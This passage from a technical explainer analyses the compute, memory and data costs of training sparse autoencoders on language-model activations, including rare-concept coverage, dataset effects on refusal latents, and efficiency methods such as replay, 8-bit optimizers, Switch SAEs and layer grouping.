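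For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, the rule calls for about a billion alive latents. Llama-3.1 8B may still have learned such a concept, since Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which would contain the concept 15,000 times. But an SAE with a billion latents on this model would have 8.2 trillion weights, a thousand times as many as the model itself, and its training state would fill the memory of more than 1,600 H100s. The usual test for dead latents, which looks for those that don't fire for 10 million tokens, would also give wrong results. A working latent that fires once in a billion tokens has a 99% chance of not firing in that span, so researchers would count it as dead.

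Frequency also matters in artificial data, where researchers know which directions an SAE should find. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 directions, some much more frequent than others, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on them. Two common types of SAE explained about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent.

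A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent by combining a latent for large non-capital cities with one for places in New York State. A narrow dictionary can also merge concepts that often occur together into one latent. Either way, the team would have no single latent to use as a detector. To find the right combination, it would need labelled examples, which it had hoped to avoid.

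### Wider dictionaries need more text

Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. To see how much text a given width requires, they trained SAEs of several widths until the error stopped falling. The number of tokens this took grew roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and as n^0.65 for GPT-4. By the second figure, a dictionary 16 times as wide needs

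16^0.65 ≈ 6 times the tokens

and, because each token also costs 16 times as much,

16 × 16^0.65 ≈ 97 times the dense SAE compute.

Templeton and colleagues instead assume that an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept. If the rarest concept in a dictionary occurs about once in n tokens, m examples of it take m × n tokens, so the text has to grow in proportion to the width. A dictionary 16 times as wide needs 16 times the tokens and 256 times the compute.

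The two estimates give different costs for the team to go from 131,072 latents and 1 billion tokens to 2.1 million latents. If the GPT-4 exponent also holds for the team's 8-billion-parameter model, the run takes 6 billion tokens and about 470 H100-hours, or $940 at $2 an hour. If the text has to grow in proportion to the number of latents, the run takes 16 billion tokens and about 1,250 H100-hours, or $2,500. The training state is 275 GB in both cases, so the team needs at least four H100s instead of one.

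The proportional estimate seems safer for rare concepts. Gao and colleagues write that their trend "must break at some point". Each token trains only the few latents that are active on it, so if the text grows more slowly than the dictionary's width, the average latent gets fewer examples. At an exponent of 0.65, making the dictionary 16 times as wide leaves the average latent with 38% as many. The overall error can stop falling before the rarest latents have had enough examples, because they contribute little to it.

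The same problem affects planning runs to give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. Templeton and colleagues chose the length of their largest run this way, and found that as compute grows, the number of latents should grow somewhat faster than the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues call this approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs, because a wider dictionary can reach a lower error without having better latents.

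Error also falls slowly with width. According to the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 results, with 32 active latents per token, an SAE with a million latents leaves about 36% of the variation unexplained and one with 16.8 million leaves 30%. About 20% would remain at any width. Shi and colleagues report a similar fit by Engels and colleagues for the Gemma Scope SAEs at one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

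unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^−0.317

This gives 31% at 16,384 latents, 22% at a million and 19% in the limit as the number of latents grows. Shi and colleagues caution that the last figure is an extrapolation beyond the widths tested for this family of SAEs, not a proven floor for every method. Gao and colleagues suspect that activations contain some unstructured noise, which no dictionary could compress well.

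With the number of active latents held constant, Gao and colleagues needed wider SAEs to reach the same error on larger base models, and the error fell more slowly as they added latents. A width that works well for an 8-billion-parameter model may therefore be too small for a 27-billion-parameter model, which also requires more compute per token.

### What the extra latents respond to

Widening a dictionary adds some latents for new concepts and others for more specific versions of concepts it already covered. Researchers call the second case feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues, for example, found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart in the same region of the smallest. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*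 likewise found that larger SAEs contain both entirely new latents and latents similar to those in smaller SAEs.

Splitting can make a detector worse. In an example that Shi and colleagues take from work on Gemma-2-2B, one latent activates on words that begin with S but not on "short", because another latent for that particular word activates instead. This is called absorption. In the experiments they review, the average absorption rate reached about 0.35 and grew with dictionary width. These experiments all tested the first letters of words, so the rate could be quite different for something like medical advice. Still, a team that found its latent in a wide dictionary would have to check which cases the latent misses.

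The features an SAE learns also depend on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. According to Shi and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that reappear from run to run carry most of the useful signal, while the unstable ones mostly respond to infrequent surface patterns in the text. The instability may therefore be most noticeable to a team looking for something rare.

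The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes a similar complaint about the Claude dictionaries. It found that only seven of 22 safety-related latents Anthropic had listed for the smallest dictionary had counterparts among those listed for the largest. This is weak evidence because, as a reader replied, Anthropic's lists were probably not exhaustive. Neither the reader nor the post's author could search the full dictionary to check.

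### What the corpus contributes

The text used to train an SAE determines which concepts it can learn and how often each one appears. In an extreme case, a reader of the same blog post trained an SAE only on chess data, using a model fine-tuned on chess, and reported that all of the SAE's latents were about chess.

The Claude experiments could not show whether the SAE's own training text matters, because that text closely resembled the model's training data, and a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training two SAEs on different text but the same small model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One was trained on the Pile, a public collection of mostly web text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations with chatbots. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens.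 The researchers put the Pile text into the model's chat format so that formatting would not explain the result.

Kissane and colleagues then tested how well each SAE captured refusal. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction" in chat models, which is the difference between the mean activations at the end of harmful and harmless instructions. They computed this direction from 64 pairs of instructions and tried to rebuild it from as few latents as possible. They needed more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

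This was hard to see from the usual quality measures. On chat text, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variation and the Pile SAE 75%. But the two latents that contributed most to refusal in the chat SAE fired at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse, while in the Pile SAE, one of the top two often fired at the end of the assistant's answers and the other on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, such as the words "bomb" and "terrorists", so a team using it to detect harmful requests would also flag news reports that mention harm.

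Kissane and colleagues' explanation is that harmful instructions are rare on the web, although text about harm is common, so an SAE with about 32,000 latents is unlikely to learn one for them. The training text mattered more than whether the model had been trained for chat. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. The evidence comes from one very small model, an older type of SAE and a single training run for each combination of model and text, and the researchers did not test whether a much wider Pile SAE would have done as well.

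Later results are milder. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) took Gemma Scope SAEs trained on pretraining-style text and trained them further on chat data. The cosine similarity between the true refusal direction and its reconstruction rose from 0.86 to 0.98 (1 is a perfect match), while other measures hardly changed. The original SAEs therefore already captured much of the refusal direction. However, this test allows any number of latents to contribute, so a good reconstruction is compatible with the problem Krzyzanowski first noticed in a Gemma Scope SAE, where refusal was spread over many latents.

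Training on general text can be enough to produce a refusal latent. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studied an instruction-tuned model using an SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on general text and the base version of the model. One latent promoted words that begin the model's refusals, such as "As". The same search found no latent for confabulation, in which a model makes up an answer. The latents most associated with wrong answers concerned topic, phrasing and formatting. The paper cites earlier work in which a model declines to answer by default and recognising a name switches that default off, so that a made-up answer occurs when the model fails to decline. If so, confabulation may have no single direction, and a wider dictionary or different text might not help.

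Web text also includes conversation, in interviews, scripts and forum posts. Templeton and colleagues used no data in Claude's chat format, yet their smallest dictionary had a latent for dialogue and assistants that was active on many chat prompts. When they forced this latent to a strongly negative value, Claude stopped presenting itself as an AI. The web text apparently provided enough examples, at least for a dictionary with a million latents.

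Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, trained SAEs on text that the models themselves generated from an empty prompt, which avoids the need for unreleased pretraining text. They trained each SAE from two random starting points and measured the share of latents that matched. For Pythia 2.8B, a base model with public training data, 29% matched with self-generated text, about 22% with each of two instruction datasets and 13% with a third. The method had no advantage over ordinary web text, though. For Llama-3.1 8B, 9% of latents matched with self-generated text, 9% with one web corpus and 11% with the Pile. Cho and colleagues conclude that web text is varied enough to cover what these models have learned.

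However, training on more varied text takes more compute. If a team mixes two equally large corpora that share few concepts, each concept becomes half as frequent. By the rule of Templeton and colleagues, the dictionary then needs twice as many alive latents to cover the same concepts, and by the proportional estimate it also needs twice as much text. Combining ten such corpora would take ten times the width, ten times the text and a hundred times the dense compute. This makes narrow corpora attractive to teams that don't need broad coverage.

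### Would finding every feature cost more than training the model?

Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet. Testing this would require an estimate of the total number of features, which they did not have. They thought that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model did.

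Llama-3.1 8B can serve as a test case. At 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. Suppose each of its 32 layers has n features and gets one SAE with n latents, none of them dead. The GPT-4 SAE had about 2,400 training tokens per latent. At the same ratio, dense training of all 32 SAEs costs

32 × 12 × 4,096 × n × 2,400n ≈ 3.8 × 10⁹ × n² FLOPs

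which equals the cost of training the model when n is about 14 million. Anthropic's statement would therefore be true of this model if a typical layer had many more features than that, and false if it had far fewer.

Readers of the blog post suggested three ways to estimate the number. For a 70-billion-parameter model with activations of 8,192 entries, their estimates were 8.5 million, 67 million and 500 million. The table scales these estimates down to Llama-3.1 8B and adds the billion latents needed for concepts that occur once in a billion tokens.

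| Basis of the estimate | Features | SAE cost relative to training the model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters divided by activation length | 2 million | 2% |
| Activation length squared | 17 million | 1.5 times |
| Memorised information, at 12 bits per feature | 57 million | 17 times |
| One latent per billion tokens | 1 billion | 5,200 times |

The first row gives the main objection to Anthropic's statement. Each direction in this model takes 4,096 numbers to store, so 8 billion parameters can hold only about 2 million directions. A complete dictionary would then be roughly as large as the model but need only about 5 billion tokens of training text, compared with the model's 15 trillion, so it could hardly cost more to train than the model.

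The weak point is the assumption that a model stores every direction separately. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove a more careful version of the bound in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. For a broad class of tasks, including logical operations on pairs of features, a network that computes m features needs at least on the order of m log m parameters. They conclude that the parameter count is a good estimator of how many features a network computes. This limit is much looser, because each feature needs only about log m parameters instead of 4,096. If we ignore the unknown constant and use base-2 logarithms, 8 billion parameters would allow nearly 300 million features. With that many features, the SAEs would cost over 400 times as much as the model.

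The bound also applies to features that a network computes, while an SAE looks for features that an activation represents. Adler and Shavit point out that representing m features can take as few as about log m neurons, exponentially fewer than computing them. The parameter count therefore makes a finite total plausible but does not refute Anthropic's statement. That statement also depends on dense arithmetic, so a method that skipped most of the multiplications could make it false without changing the number of features. Templeton and colleagues themselves called for much more efficient algorithms.

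Research from 2025 and 2026 raises doubts about whether a model has a single number of features. Shi and colleagues argue that the question "How many features does a model have?" mixes up several quantities: the features a layer can represent, those that can be read out together, those the network can compute, and the width of the dictionary, which researchers choose. They find no evidence for a single correct width. In one experiment they describe, the data had exactly two underlying features, yet a random dictionary with 1,000 latents achieved a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two. A falling loss therefore doesn't prove that an SAE is finding more of what the model represents.

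Some features may also be curves or surfaces instead of single directions. The days of the week, for instance, form a circle in some models. An SAE can keep reducing its error by adding latents that each cover a small part of such a shape. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show in a mathematical model that under some conditions this leaves an SAE with far fewer features than latents. They offer only a preliminary discussion of whether real SAEs meet those conditions. Shi and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues (2026) later found signs of this in Llama-3.1 8B, where SAEs used many more latents for such a shape than it has dimensions. For calendar years, most of the dictionaries had some latents for particular decades and others for the last digit.

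## Ways to make sparse autoencoder training cheaper

The team's SAE with 131,072 latents costs about $20 to train, so savings only start to matter when the team wants a million latents or an SAE for every layer. Researchers have found ways to cut each part of the cost: the stored activations, the GPU memory, the arithmetic and the number of SAEs. They usually report little loss of quality, but they mostly measure quality as an average over ordinary text. Rare concepts barely affect that average, even though they are the main reason to train a wide dictionary.

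### Storage: reusing a small set of activations

If an SAE sees every activation only once, the team has to generate, and perhaps store, one activation for every training token. Reusing activations is an old idea. The SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) were trained with one to three passes over 5 to 50 million activations, which took less than an hour on a single Nvidia A40. Koriagin and colleagues measured how much a team can reuse activations.

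The researchers trained 96 SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, using web text. The dictionaries had about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 128,000 latents, and training lasted 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion tokens. For each of these twelve combinations, they varied the number of distinct activations stored in the buffer, from the full training length down to 1/128 of it. An SAE with the smallest buffer went through the same activations 128 times. The amount of training stayed the same within each combination, so any difference in quality came from the variety of the data.

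Explained variance rose steeply as the buffer grew and then levelled off. The table gives the smallest buffer that came within 0.005 of the best result in the longest runs. Storing all 1.28 billion activations would take 10.5 TB.

| Latents | Best explained variance | Activations needed | Disk space | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.653 | 20 million | 0.16 TB | 64 times |
| 32,000 | 0.681 | 40 million | 0.33 TB | 32 times |
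| 64,000 | 0.703 | 80 million | 0.66 TB | 16 times |
| 128,000 | 0.720 | 160 million | 1.3 TB | 8 times |

Each doubling of the dictionary's width doubled the buffer, which held about 1,200 activations per latent. If this continues beyond the widths tested, a dictionary with a million latents would need a buffer of 1.3 billion activations, or 10.5 TB. With replay, storage therefore grows with the width of the dictionary but not with the length of training.

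To predict the effect of replay, Koriagin and colleagues convert a buffer into an equivalent number of fresh activations. They assume that the value of another pass decays exponentially with the number of earlier passes. For a buffer of U activations and R repeats after the first pass, this gives

N_eff = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

R\* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. When R is much smaller than R\*, a repeat is worth nearly as much as fresh data. When R is much larger, N_eff approaches U × (1 + R\*) and further passes add almost nothing. In the fitted law, R\* falls from about 24 at 16,000 latents to 8 at 128,000, so repeats lose value sooner in wider dictionaries. At 128,000 latents, eight passes over 160 million activations (R = 7) are worth about 910 million fresh ones, compared with 1.28 billion for a run of the same length without replay. The predicted loss of explained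 variance is about 0.003.

However often the SAE goes through the buffer, it can't learn a concept that the buffer doesn't contain. If a concept occurs on a share p of all tokens, and tokens are independent, a buffer of U activations misses it completely with probability

(1 − p)^U ≈ e^(−pU)

If a concept occurs once in 100 million tokens (p = 10⁻⁸), the probability that a buffer of 40 million activations misses it is e^(−0.4), or about 0.67. A run on 1.28 billion fresh activations would almost certainly include the concept, with about 13 examples expected. The formula underestimates the chance of a miss on real text, as Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge, because the activations are correlated. If every document that contains the concept contains it 20 times, the buffer has a 98% chance of missing it.

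This is less of a problem if the buffer grows with the dictionary. By the frequency rule of Templeton and colleagues, this concept is about 3,000 times too rare to have an even chance of getting a latent in a dictionary of 32,000, so the SAE would almost certainly have missed it anyway. With 1,200 activations per latent, a concept just common enough to have an even chance appears about 1,200 times in the buffer, whatever the dictionary's width. It would be a mistake to train a wide dictionary on a buffer sized for a narrow one.

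Replay also saves computation, because the base model processes only the text in the buffer. For the team's run on 1 billion tokens, a buffer of 160 million activations would cut the base model's work from 8.0 × 10¹⁸ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and the whole run from 10 hours to about 5.4. For a dictionary with 16,384 latents, a buffer of 20 million activations would cut the total arithmetic to a ninth. With 16.8 million latents, replay would save only about 1%, because nearly all the computation is in the SAE itself. These figures are theoretical because Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times.

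The same levelling-off appeared at an early and a late layer, in three sizes of Qwen3 and with other kinds of text. At 32,000 latents and 640 million training tokens, Python code needed a buffer of 40 million activations and mathematical text needed 80 million. The saving also depends on how much loss the team accepts. At the same training length and 128,000 latents, halving the tolerance to 0.0025 doubled the necessary buffer from 80 million to 160 million activations. Each setting in the main experiment had only one training run, so small differences between neighbouring buffer sizes may be chance.

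### Memory: fewer bits per number

In full precision, training takes 16 bytes of memory per weight, half of it for the two running averages that Adam keeps. In August 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* by chanind-goodfire, which tests eleven ways of storing and multiplying these numbers with fewer bits. The tests cover one layer each of two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B. The recommended recipe keeps the weights in 16 bits and the running averages in 8, which cuts memory to about 6 bytes per weight.

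A second change reduces the memory needed for latent values. An ordinary training step stores the values of all latents for every token in the batch. The step can instead work through the dictionary in blocks of 65,536 latents and recompute what each block needs, which gives the same result but takes longer. The table shows what both changes did on one H100, with batches of 4,096 tokens from Gemma-2-2B.

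| Latents | Precision | Training step | Peak memory | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262,144 | Full | Ordinary | 49.6 GiB | 0.18 |
| 262,144 | 16-bit weights, 8-bit averages | Ordinary | 22.5 GiB | 0.13 |
| 524,288 | 16-bit weights, 8-bit averages | Ordinary | 44.6 GiB | 0.26 |
| 524,288 | 16-bit weights, 8-bit averages | Recomputed | 22.9 GiB | 0.35 |
| 1,048,576 | 16-bit weights, 8-bit averages | Recomputed | 45.5 GiB | 0.80 |

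At full precision, 524,288 latents fit on the GPU with recomputation, but a million do not. Low precision allows one more doubling of the width. A programming detail can easily undo these savings. In the first attempt, all eleven recipes hit the same limit because the program kept a few small quantities in full precision, which converted the largest array in the calculation to full precision too.

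The million-latent SAE trained on the same GPU that held Gemma-2-2B, but only for 200 steps, or about 819,000 tokens. That is less than one token per latent, so the run showed that training fits on the GPU but not whether it would produce a good SAE. At the measured speed, training on 1 billion tokens would take 53 hours. Training on the 16 billion tokens that Lieberum and colleagues used for their SAEs of this width would take 35 days.

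The team's 8-billion-parameter model has longer activation vectors, so each latent needs more memory. At 6 bytes per weight, 524,288 latents take 26 GB, and the base model and latent values add roughly another 26 GB. An SAE of this size is four times as wide as the team's first and fits comfortably on an H100. A million latents would take 52 GB, leaving very little room for the base model and latent values.

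To measure the loss of quality, chanind-goodfire trained 72 SAEs with 32,768 latents on 500 million tokens each and ran k-sparse probes on 113 classification tasks. Storing the running averages in 8 bits lowered the mean AUROC by 0.0027 on Gemma and 0.0015 on Qwen. Full-precision SAEs that differed only in their random seed varied by 0.0056 and 0.0040, so any loss from 8-bit storage was too small to detect with this test. Using 4 bits did lower the scores on both models. It also took more memory than 8 bits, because the software expanded all the compressed averages at once during each update.

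The SAE with 8-bit averages did much worse than the full-precision one on the first token of each sequence. Its reconstruction error there was 23 times as high on Gemma and 5.6 times as high on Qwen. Activations at this position are unusually large, about 14 times the normal length in Gemma, and the study had left them out of training.

Stochastic rounding in the optimizer removed most of this error. Suppose a running average can take only whole-number values and each step should raise it by 0.2. Ordinary rounding returns it to its old value every time. Stochastic rounding raises it by 1 with a probability of 20%, so after 100 steps it has risen by about 20. This change reduced the error on Gemma's first tokens from 23 times to 2.1 times that of full precision. It used no extra memory, and each step took 1.6% longer.

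An 8-bit optimizer can disrupt the training of SAEs that learn a threshold for each latent, such as JumpReLU SAEs, by rounding away most of the updates to the thresholds. With otherwise identical settings, the SAE had 70 active latents per token with the 8-bit optimizer and 17 at full precision, but the training loss showed no sign of a problem. Keeping the optimizer's averages in full precision for the thresholds alone largely restored normal behaviour, though this evidence comes from a single short run.

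### Arithmetic: skipping most of the multiplications

The 12dn FLOPs of a dense training step consist of six matrix multiplications of 2dn each. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU programs (kernels) that skip the inactive latents in five of them. The exception is the encoder's forward pass, which has to calculate every latent's score to find the k largest. In theory, the kernels reduce the compute for a step by up to a factor of six. In practice, they found that the encoder's forward pass took up much of the remaining compute, and the scores took up much of the memory. At the largest scales, a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs, but they still had to split their 16-million-latent SAE into 512 parts.

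For the team's SAE, the kernels would cut the SAE step from 6.4 to about 1.1 billion FLOPs per token. Most of the remaining compute would be the base model's 8 billion FLOPs per token, which replay would reduce. Together, the kernels and replay would shorten the run from 10 hours to about 1.7, if the sparse kernels used the GPU as efficiently as dense arithmetic does.

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid most of the dense encoder pass as well. They divide the dictionary among N smaller SAEs, called experts. A router, which is a small matrix with one row per expert, scores each activation and sends it to the expert with the highest score. Only that expert's latents can be active, so a training step costs about

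12 × d × n / N FLOPs per token

The router might send nearly all inputs to a few experts, so an extra loss term encourages an even distribution. With eight experts, the team's SAE step would take 0.8 billion FLOPs per token, even without sparse kernels.

Mudide and colleagues tested this mainly on GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents per SAE or per expert and about 820 million tokens. Switch SAEs often needed about a tenth of the compute of ordinary TopK SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error. But they needed more latents to do so, because their error was consistently higher at equal width. The method therefore uses less computation but more memory, because the weights and running averages of every expert must be stored even though each token uses only one expert. Mudide and colleagues expect the greatest benefit in large runs, where each expert can run on its own GPU.

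The higher error probably comes from duplication. If two experts receive text about Paris, each needs a latent for it. In Switch SAEs, 5 to 10% of latents had a near copy elsewhere in the dictionary, while ordinary TopK SAEs had none. Mudide and colleagues suspect that the copies are mostly of common concepts. Rare concepts could then be harder to learn, both because the copies take up latents and because the router may divide the few examples among several experts. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) also identifies duplication as the main weakness. To reduce it, the paper uses two or more experts per token and picks the most active latents from all of them, which loses part of the compute saving.

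*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* reports only one test on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, using 65,536 latents and eight experts. The Switch SAE explained 95.5% of the variance in the residual stream, compared with 96.1% for TopK. The gap was larger at other sites, such as the MLP output at layer 8 of GPT-2, where the Switch SAE explained 73% and TopK explained 78%.

Another approach keeps the dictionary whole and makes the encoder smaller. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, build each latent out of two simpler units. Suppose a group has four units of one kind and four of another. The encoder calculates eight scores, and each of the 16 possible pairs becomes a latent with the value

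z = √(u × v) if both scores u and v are positive, and 0 otherwise

Scores of 4 and 9 give a latent a value of 6, while scores of 4 and −1 give 0. The encoder thus does half as many multiplications as there are latents to score. Individual units are often hard to interpret, but pairs are easier. In one example, one unit responded to the suffix "-like", compass directions and spirituality, and another responded to specific names and terms. The latent that combined them responded to medical words for steroids and hormones.

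On Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, with 16,000 to 65,000 latents, the method cut the encoder's FLOPs by more than 40% while reducing explained variance by less than 1%. It also reduced the absorption of general latents by more specific ones. The method saves compute in the encoder's forward pass, so it complements the sparse kernels. Kurochkin and colleagues also combined it with Switch SAEs and matched the ordinary Switch version in most settings. A small team can use such a method cheaply but would have struggled to afford developing it, since the experiments took about 330 H100-days, or roughly $16,000 at $2 an hour.

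### One SAE in place of several

A team that wants to cover a whole model can also train fewer SAEs. Neighbouring layers have similar residual streams, because each layer only adds to what is already there. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, measured the angles between the activations of different layers, put similar layers into groups and trained one SAE per group. If A is the cost of generating the activations, T the cost of training one SAE, L the number of layers and G the number of groups, the saving is

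1 − (A + G × T) / (A + L × T)

The method saved 43%, 53% and 54% of the FLOPs on Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, respectively, using 1 billion tokens per SAE. Explained variance fell by about 0.015, and automated tests of how well descriptions fit the latents gave nearly the same scores. If the 32 layers of Llama-3.1 8B also formed 16 groups, the saving at 131,072 latents would be 46%, but the study tested no model close to that size.

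Grouped SAEs should be compared with other methods that use the same compute. When Ghilardi and colleagues instead trained a separate, narrower SAE for every layer, the reconstructions were slightly worse. Replacing the 1-billion-parameter model's activations with these reconstructions raised its prediction loss by 8.1%, against 6.4% for the grouped SAEs. Grouping also keeps each dictionary at full width, which should help with rare concepts. However, a grouped SAE takes each training activation from a randomly chosen layer, so in a group of three it trains on only a third as many examples from each layer as a single-layer SAE would.

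In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on all layers at once. They report reconstruction errors comparable to those of single-layer SAEs, whereas Ghilardi and colleagues got their worst results when one SAE covered all layers. Lawson and colleagues trained such SAEs only on models with 70 and 160 million parameters. However, they found that neighbouring layers become more similar as models grow, at least up to 2.8 billion parameters, so sharing an SAE across layers may work better in larger models.

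A team that needs a separate SAE for each layer can start training one from the trained weights of another layer's SAE. Ghilardi and colleagues report that this worked in their earlier research, both from earlier to later layers and from later to earlier ones. It should work best between neighbouring layers, since an SAE reconstructs activations less well the further they are from the layer it was trained on.

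Researchers also repeat training to get SAEs with different sparsity. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) replaces these runs with one. Its SAE ranks the active latents by value and computes the reconstruction from the largest latent alone, then from the largest two, and so on up to 128. The loss is the average error of these reconstructions. In the earlier example with the activation (1.3, 1.5, 1.0), the squared error is 1.02 with one latent, 0.02 with two and zero with three, so the loss up to three latents is 0.35. The loss in ordinary TopK training at k = 3 would include only the zero error, so it would not push the first latent to be useful by itself.

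On Gemma-2 2B, with 65,536 latents and 1 billion training tokens, this one SAE matched or beat separately trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at 32, 64 and 128 active latents. A training step took no longer than with the TopK kernels of Gao and colleagues. For a suite with five levels of sparsity, the method could therefore cut SAE training by up to 80%. For the 96-SAE suite that covers every layer and site of the 8-billion-parameter model, that would be about 445 H100-hours instead of 2,200.

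### What average scores miss

Explained variance depends little on rare concepts. If a concept occurs once in a million tokens and accounts for a tenth of the variation when it does, an SAE that fails to learn it loses about 10⁻⁷ in explained variance. A dictionary with a million latents could miss 50,000 such concepts before its score fell by 0.005, the difference that Koriagin and colleagues treat as negligible.

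Probing benchmarks are not much more sensitive. When Koriagin and colleagues varied the buffer from 5 million to 640 million activations, the accuracy of sparse probes hardly changed, even though the smallest buffers clearly worsened reconstruction. chanind-goodfire compared twelve SAEs that shared one low-precision recipe but differed in width and training length. Their probing scores differed by at most 0.017, less than the benchmark could reliably distinguish. Yet the ratio of their error on the first tokens of sequences to their error on ordinary tokens ranged from 8 to 5,500, and tended to rise with both width and training length. Widening a full-precision SAE from 32,768 to 131,072 latents also raised the ratio, from 2.8 to 17.

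Still, these results do not prove that low precision loses rare concepts. Every sequence has a first token, which is unusual because its activation is so large. The study also held out a group of tokens with smaller activations than normal, and all eleven recipes came close to full precision on them. The failure therefore depends on activation size, not on unfamiliarity alone. A rare medical term with an activation of ordinary size might be unaffected by low precision.

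Another remedy for very large activations doesn't involve precision. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests an SAE that handles the direction of greatest variation separately and adds it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the harm that SAE reconstructions did to the model's predictions by 44% for Qwen-2.5-7B but only 3% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the team would gain little from it.

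Some quality measures count latents that rarely fire as failures. Balagansky and colleagues call a latent "almost dead" if it fires less than once in 100,000 tokens, and they present having few of these as an advantage. That threshold is a reasonable warning sign in a dictionary of 65,536 latents, but in a dictionary of a million, many working latents would fire less often than that.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test on artificial data, generating activations from 3,072 to 12,288 known directions and training SAEs of matching width. Recovery of those directions fell sharply as the dictionaries grew and as some directions became much rarer than others. Even when all directions were equally common, the average similarity between the true directions and those of a TopK SAE dropped from 0.98 in the smallest dictionary to 0.18 in the largest.

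Choi and colleagues attribute part of this to the encoder, which estimates all the latent values in one pass. They replaced it with a search for the best values for each activation separately, and recovered nearly all the directions in every setting. The search takes many steps per activation instead of one, so the ordinary encoder already saves compute, but it may miss some of the directions that a wide dictionary is meant to find.

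To check a cheaper method, a team can train one SAE with it and one without, then run Templeton and colleagues' test of common and rare names on both. Two narrow SAEs would be enough for a first check, using more common names to match their smaller size.

### Which savings multiply

Savings multiply when they affect different parts of the training cost. Replay reduces the number of tokens that the base model has to process. Kernels, Switch SAEs and factorized encoders reduce the cost of each SAE step, and sharing reduces the number of SAEs. Savings on the same part can overlap. For example, a Switch SAE with eight experts already skips seven-eighths of the dense arithmetic, so sparse kernels can't save that part again. But the kernels leave one multiplication dense, and Switch SAEs and factorized encoders both reduce it, so either can add to the kernels' savings.

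The table applies three of the methods to an SAE with a million latents, trained on the 8-billion-parameter model's activations over 16 billion tokens. It assumes 1,200 stored activations per latent and the full sixfold saving from kernels.

| | Ordinary training | Replay, sparse kernels and 8-bit averages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model to mid-depth (FLOPs) | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| SAE steps (FLOPs) | 8.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
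| H100-hours at 40% utilization | 670 | 100 |
| Training state | 137 GB | 52 GB |
| Stored activations, 16-bit | 131 TB | 10.5 TB |

At $2 an hour, the cost falls from about $1,340 to $200. The lower figure is optimistic, since chanind-goodfire's million-latent run reached only about 15% of the H100's theoretical peak by the formula for dense training, partly because recomputation adds work. At that rate, the cheaper run would take about 270 hours and cost $540. The buffer size is also an extrapolation, because Koriagin and colleagues tested replay only up to 128,000 latents.

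With all of these methods, every weight still has to fit in memory. Wider dictionaries still need more text, since none of the methods lets an SAE learn a concept from fewer examples. Testing the SAE and labelling its latents also cost the same as before. Ghilardi and colleagues note that labelling can cost thousands of dollars even when a language model writes the descriptions, so labelling a wide dictionary may well cost more than training it.

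## Reusing published sparse autoencoders and training narrow ones

A team that can't afford to train a broad SAE can download one that a larger group has trained, or train a small one on text about a single subject. Downloading is free, but the SAE may not suit the exact version of the model the team uses, or may lack a latent for the concept the team wants to study. Training a narrow SAE on the 8-billion-parameter model can cost as little as 12 cents, but the SAE can only learn from the text the team gives it.

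### What a team can download

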